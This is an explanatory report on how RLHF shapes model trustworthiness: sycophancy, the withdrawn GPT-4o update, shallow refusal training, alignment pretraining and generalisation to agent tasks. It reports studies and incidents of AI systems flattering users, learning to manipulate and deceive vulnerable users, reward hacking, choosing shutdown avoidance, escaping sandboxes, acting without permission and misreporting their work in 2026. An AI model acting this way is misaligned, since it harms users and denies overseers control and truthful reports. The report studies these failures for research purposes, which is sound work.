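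To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, so a model trained on these scores would learn to go along with the user in those cases.

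In best-of-n selection, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicted. This is partly to be expected when selecting by the same kind of score. The result still supports the theory, because the researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model. However, the prompts were artificial, and companies may use better reward models than the public ones.

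Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the old model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the example where agreement scores 1 point higher, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 30%. The researchers prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all models no more sycophantic than the old one. The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse but does not remove what was already there.

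The penalty needs a detector for agreement, and a model in training may exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. Developers would also need to know which user beliefs are false, which is easy on a test set with known answers but hard in conversations where a rater might be misled too. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, although they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

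### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this problem in a product. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

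OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, described the new answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. The follow-up, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, gave more detail about the cause and described how the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

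OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

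A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, and user ratings score agreement 2 points above corrections. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.4 points overall. At 50%, agreement leads by 0.5. With β at 1/3, the 20% weighting lowers agreement from 30% to 11%, while the 50% weighting raises it from 30% to 66%. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and either signal might look useful when tested alone.

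The update had passed most of the company's checks. Tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users' ratings and usage suggested that they liked the new version.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, even though its guidelines for the model discouraged the behaviour and its researchers had discussed the risk. Some of the experts who tried the model before release reported that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable measurements and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

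Most of the checks could not have shown whether the model had learned to please users. The trial measured approval, and the new training signal had also been built from approval, so a model that pleased users would do well on both. The expert testers were the main source of evidence that did not depend on whether users liked the answers.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when other measurements look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. For training, it intended to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions. This could help if people eventually notice bad advice, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

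OpenAI wrote these accounts of its own mistake within days. It did not report retraining the model without the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

### Users who rate answers about themselves

Unlike most paid raters, users who press thumbs up often rate advice about their own lives, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that these users may favour answers that take their side. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares any mistaken belief the prompt expresses.

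Training on user feedback can also teach a model to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

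RLHF's formula adjusts the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt, which makes it less surprising that a model can learn to manipulate only vulnerable users. If something in a conversation reveals that a user is easily manipulated, the manipulative answer can score highest in that conversation and nowhere else. Ordinary testing might miss this, because a random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including nobody from the vulnerable 2%, and average satisfaction would look fine. The experiment shows that such targeting can emerge but not how often it does in products, since simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones.

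Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared human preferences collected in three ways. The Meta researchers objected that earlier work had often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a model should agree with a user who is right. They had an AI judge rate how far each answer validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved that validation. In a check of 299 examples, the judge agreed with the majority of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

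The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the more validating answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less validating one was.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
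| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right, for example on accurate factual claims. These results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. Sharma and colleagues had studied part of the first dataset, and some of the preference they found for matching a user's beliefs may have been a preference for agreeing with correct beliefs.

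But the Chatbot Arena users rewarded validation most when it endorsed mistaken claims about morality and relationships, which a model should have resisted doing. Their preference for validation was also about twice as large when the stakes were high. This fits the suspicion that people are poor judges of advice about themselves. The datasets differ in their prompts and models as well as in who was choosing, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chooser being the user.

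Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even appropriate agreement in training data could cause a problem. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it when users are wrong. They suggest balancing the data with enough cases that call for correction. They did not train a model on any of the three datasets to measure the effect.

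### Agreement without human raters

An AI judge's instructions can bias it towards sycophantic answers, even though it has no feelings to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

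The researchers trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning under 20 pairs of rubrics. In each pair, one rubric emphasised a value and the other its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show its opposite. The difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000.

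The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment still shows that replacing human raters with a written standard doesn't remove the pressure to agree if the standard rewards agreement.

They found a larger effect without any further training. Many assistants receive a profile of the user or records of earlier conversations with each new message. The researchers gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional person who wrote them. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points when it came directly before the message. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. Putting that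 conversation between the profile and the message cut the profile's effect to about 4 points.

Training presumably made these models respond to information about a user, but this experiment cannot show which stage of training did this. Even without a profile, the models more often gave misleading answers to the users least likely to question them. They agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it.

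The user profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can therefore be given information about the user without becoming much more agreeable.

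## Does good behaviour carry over to situations no rater judged?

Trustworthy behaviour includes what a model does when nobody checks, and raters judge only a tiny share of the situations it will meet. The formula for ideal RLHF describes how training changes answers to the prompts used in training. For other prompts, the result depends on how the network generalises, which researchers have to find out by testing.

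### Instructions in French, questions about code

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported a hopeful sign that good behaviour carries over. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, though both made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. For example, when asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories.

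GPT-3 had already learned some French and programming in pretraining. Feedback training seems to have taught it to treat a text as a request, even when the text was not in English. But the researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this and did not measure how often it happened. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

InstructGPT's readiness to follow instructions carried over. This makes a model more useful but not necessarily more trustworthy, since InstructGPT followed harmful instructions too. The habit of rejecting false premises in questions carried over less well. InstructGPT sometimes accepted them, and the researchers suspected this was because few of its training prompts contained any.

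### A thousand examples

Later training may mainly change how a model presents abilities it already has. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, which is at least compatible with this view.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, using the likelihood loss and no comparisons. They took 750 examples from community websites and wrote most of the others themselves in a uniform style.

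Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The crowdworkers' choices also measure only approval. Zhou and colleagues ran two small tests that bear more directly on trust. In one, they used 20 prompts unlike any training example in format, and rated 45% of LIMA's answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in their main sample of 50 prompts. These samples are too small to show a clear difference.

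The other test used 30 sensitive prompts, and only 13 of the training examples were similar. LIMA answered 24 of the 30 safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit. Training on a few examples taught the model the format of a good answer but was not enough for it to recognise the intent behind a request.

Critics objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a measurable quantity:

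C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses model θ and scores at least δ on task T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. The hypothesis claims that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

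The best possible result sometimes required much longer programs. For the smallest pretrained model, performance on the maths problems kept improving until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, although post-training had included practice problems for this test. On this account, post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach.

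Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following, but not safety. A short program can still make a large difference to trust. The rule "admit when you do not know" takes fewer than 30 bytes, and a model that reliably followed it would be much more trustworthy. It is harder to know whether a model applies such a rule in every situation.

### The first few words of an answer

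Safety training sometimes affects little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, but those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The pretrained models had seen refusals in their pretraining text and could continue one without safety training.

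Qi and colleagues measured how much the trained model's probabilities differed from the pretrained model's at each token of harmful answers. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once an answer has begun to comply, the trained model continues it much as the pretrained one would.

They think this happens because training contains little to correct it. People who write example refusals do not begin with harmful help and then stop. In RLHF, the reward model scores only answers that the language model writes. If a model opens 999 out of 1,000 answers to harmful requests with a refusal, only about 10 in 10,000 will open without one.

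The ideal RLHF formula doesn't have this gap. Suppose that before RLHF, a model that has begun badly turns back 5% of the time, and that turning back scores 3 points higher than continuing. With β at 1, ideal training would raise that rate to 51%, however rare bad beginnings are. Real training has almost no answers that begin badly to learn from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a related result for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Under its assumptions, later tokens contribute very little to the signal that adjusts the network.

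Developers can extend the effect further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made its safety more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training on comparisons lowered the probability of unsafe text much more than standard direct preference optimisation did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the researchers' scale. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for models that reason before they answer. Its effect on safety prompts persisted through the reasoning and the answer.

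The models may also detect more harm than they act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a model's internal activity partway through its answers and found that the differences between harmful and harmless answers became clearer in that activity as the answers went on.

### How much is presentation?

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the training after pretraining concerns presentation. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained Llama 2 model to copy the token probabilities of Meta's chat version. This can change which words the model picks, but not how the rest of the network processes the text. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

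| Test | Pretrained | Only the last layer changed | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems solved | 7% | 23% | 32% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful-request score (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Across both model sizes in the study, the last layer alone recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% in truthfulness and 58% in maths. On a problem asking for the total cost of some pastries, the pretrained model added three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the new last layer, the model set out the right steps in the style of the chat version, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694.

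Vergara-Browne and colleagues doubt that the last layer is the right boundary, since knowledge elsewhere in the network may be just as easy to bring out. The chat version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the results do not isolate the effect of human comparisons. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that such experiments fit the superficial view for some models but do not establish that post-training affects only style. The truthfulness results support that caution, because about a fifth of the gain lay outside the last layer.

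Safety tests that use openly harmful requests may overstate the safety of a model that has learned only to spot such requests. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text on cases where the user stated no bad intent and the danger lay in an action's consequences. Direct preference optimisation on safety comparisons helped much more with openly malicious requests than with these hidden dangers. It lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's performance, and its largest effects on that model's word choice increasingly concerned format. Giving the same model written safety principles improved its results considerably. The model could evidently recognise many of the dangers, but training on the comparisons had not taught it to look for them.

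### Preferences from the start of pretraining

If training after pretraining changes a model only superficially, developers could introduce preferences earlier. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on text that automatic tools scored for toxic language, personal details or badly formatted code.

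The method that worked best overall put a marker before each sentence or line of code to label it good or bad. The model learned to predict text after either marker, and the researchers supplied the "good" marker when they used the model. It could therefore learn from bad text without imitating it. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model pretrained in the ordinary way, and it performed about as well on standard language tests.

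The researchers also started pretraining some models in the ordinary way and introduced the scores only for the last half or tenth of training. For personal details, where a lower result is better, the result was 0.0013 when the scores were used throughout, 0.0018 when they were used for the last half and 0.0023 when they were used for the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is far more than developers usually devote to fine-tuning.

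The advantage also held for prompts designed to cause trouble. The researchers had another language model search for prompts that drew out personal details. After ten rounds of searching, the model trained with scores throughout did only as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

These results support introducing preferences early, but no person rated anything in the experiment. The same tools scored the training text and the models' output, so the test could not show whether the models had learned to exploit the tools' mistakes. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out of the comparison because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore does not compare early preferences with a well-functioning version of RLHF.

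Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the text about AI in the pretraining data. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining text consisted of documents, written by other models, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a good and a bad action in each scenario. The bad action usually offered the AI system some advantage, such as avoiding a shutdown.

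The added documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had not generated documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The improvement therefore carried over to new scenarios, though both sets came from writing about AI safety and had the same format.

Both models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. Tice and colleagues note that the safety examples in this later training were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the questions were about topics such as deception and the pursuit of power. Training against the first kind of harm seems to have given limited protection against the second.

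Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining brought most of the benefit, so an early start may matter less than Korbak and colleagues' results suggest. The model also learned from the documents by imitation, without any ratings. And a model that picks the right action from two options may not take that action when it has to act.

### Good behaviour in chat, misbehaviour in agent tasks

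A study Anthropic published in November 2025 examined this difference between answering and acting. In training of the kind Anthropic uses for its products, models that learned to reward hack (earn a high score without doing the task as intended) also began to misbehave in other ways.

The researchers then gave the models feedback training on chat prompts. Afterwards the models behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only replying. More varied feedback training helped.

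The misbehaviour came from the earlier reward hacking, so this is not evidence that human feedback makes models worse. But it suggests that feedback training can remove a fault from the situations developers test most and leave it elsewhere. Suppose a model never misbehaves in chat but does so in 20% of agent tasks. A test with 95% chat prompts and 5% agent tasks would find misbehaviour in only 1% of cases.

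More varied training is a practical remedy when developers can foresee the kinds of task a model will face. Raters would also have to judge long records of actions, where they are most likely to see only part of what happened.

### Two models with the same score

Some critics think more varied prompts would not be enough. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), considers a developer who uses human feedback to train one very powerful model on many kinds of task, from writing software to forecasting. She worries that rewarding what looks good cannot separate a model that shares the developer's aims from one that has only learned what people reward.

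Ratings would not help a developer tell which kind of model they have if both kinds would give the same answers to every rated prompt. Suppose the developer initially thinks the first kind is nine times as likely as the second. Both kinds are equally likely to produce the answers that raters see, so the odds remain nine to one however many ratings the developer collects. If raters sometimes prefer a convincing error, the second kind can score higher.

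The two kinds would differ only when the rewarded answer isn't what the developer wants, for example when a model could gain something by breaking a rule and its input suggests that nobody will notice. A test of that situation works only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

Supporters can reply that a model may be more likely to learn one rule than another even when both would earn the same scores in training. The rule "follow instructions in English" fitted InstructGPT's training data almost as well as the rule "follow instructions", but the model learned something closer to the broader rule. Tice and colleagues' model made better choices in scenarios that none of its added documents covered. Networks seem to learn some rules more readily than others, and developers can study which ones by testing models on tasks unlike those in training.

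This reply counts strongly against the claim that good behaviour never extends beyond what raters saw. It is a weaker reason to trust any particular model, because similar tests found that doubt about false premises carried over poorly and that good behaviour in chat did not extend to agent tasks. None of these experiments tested the case that concerns Cotra, a model that can work out what its developers want to see and behave accordingly. Her argument shows that ratings alone could not rule out such a model, but not that training is likely to produce one.

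### Agents that exceeded their authorisation in 2026

Several events in 2026 made the question more pressing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to work offline, got past network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when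 that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

These events show that post-training as a whole did not reliably keep the models within their limits, but human feedback alone cannot be blamed for them. Developers also train such models on tasks that a program checks. If the program rewards only finished tasks, a model gets no reward for stopping to ask permission. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. Human raters may also have contributed, for instance by approving confident reports of work they had not seen. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

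Training for other goals can also weaken good behaviour that a model has already learned. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to follow instructions with versions further trained in reasoning. One group of these versions was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded signs of good reasoning, such as correct answers. Under neutral instructions, this group's average toxicity score was 31.4%, compared with 17.7% for the models they started from. When the instructions prohibited toxic language, the scores were 20.9% and 13.5%. The study tested publicly available models on text prompts, so its results do not explain what OpenAI's agents did. But they give developers a reason to repeat their tests of trustworthiness after every later stage of training, including those that involve no human judgement.
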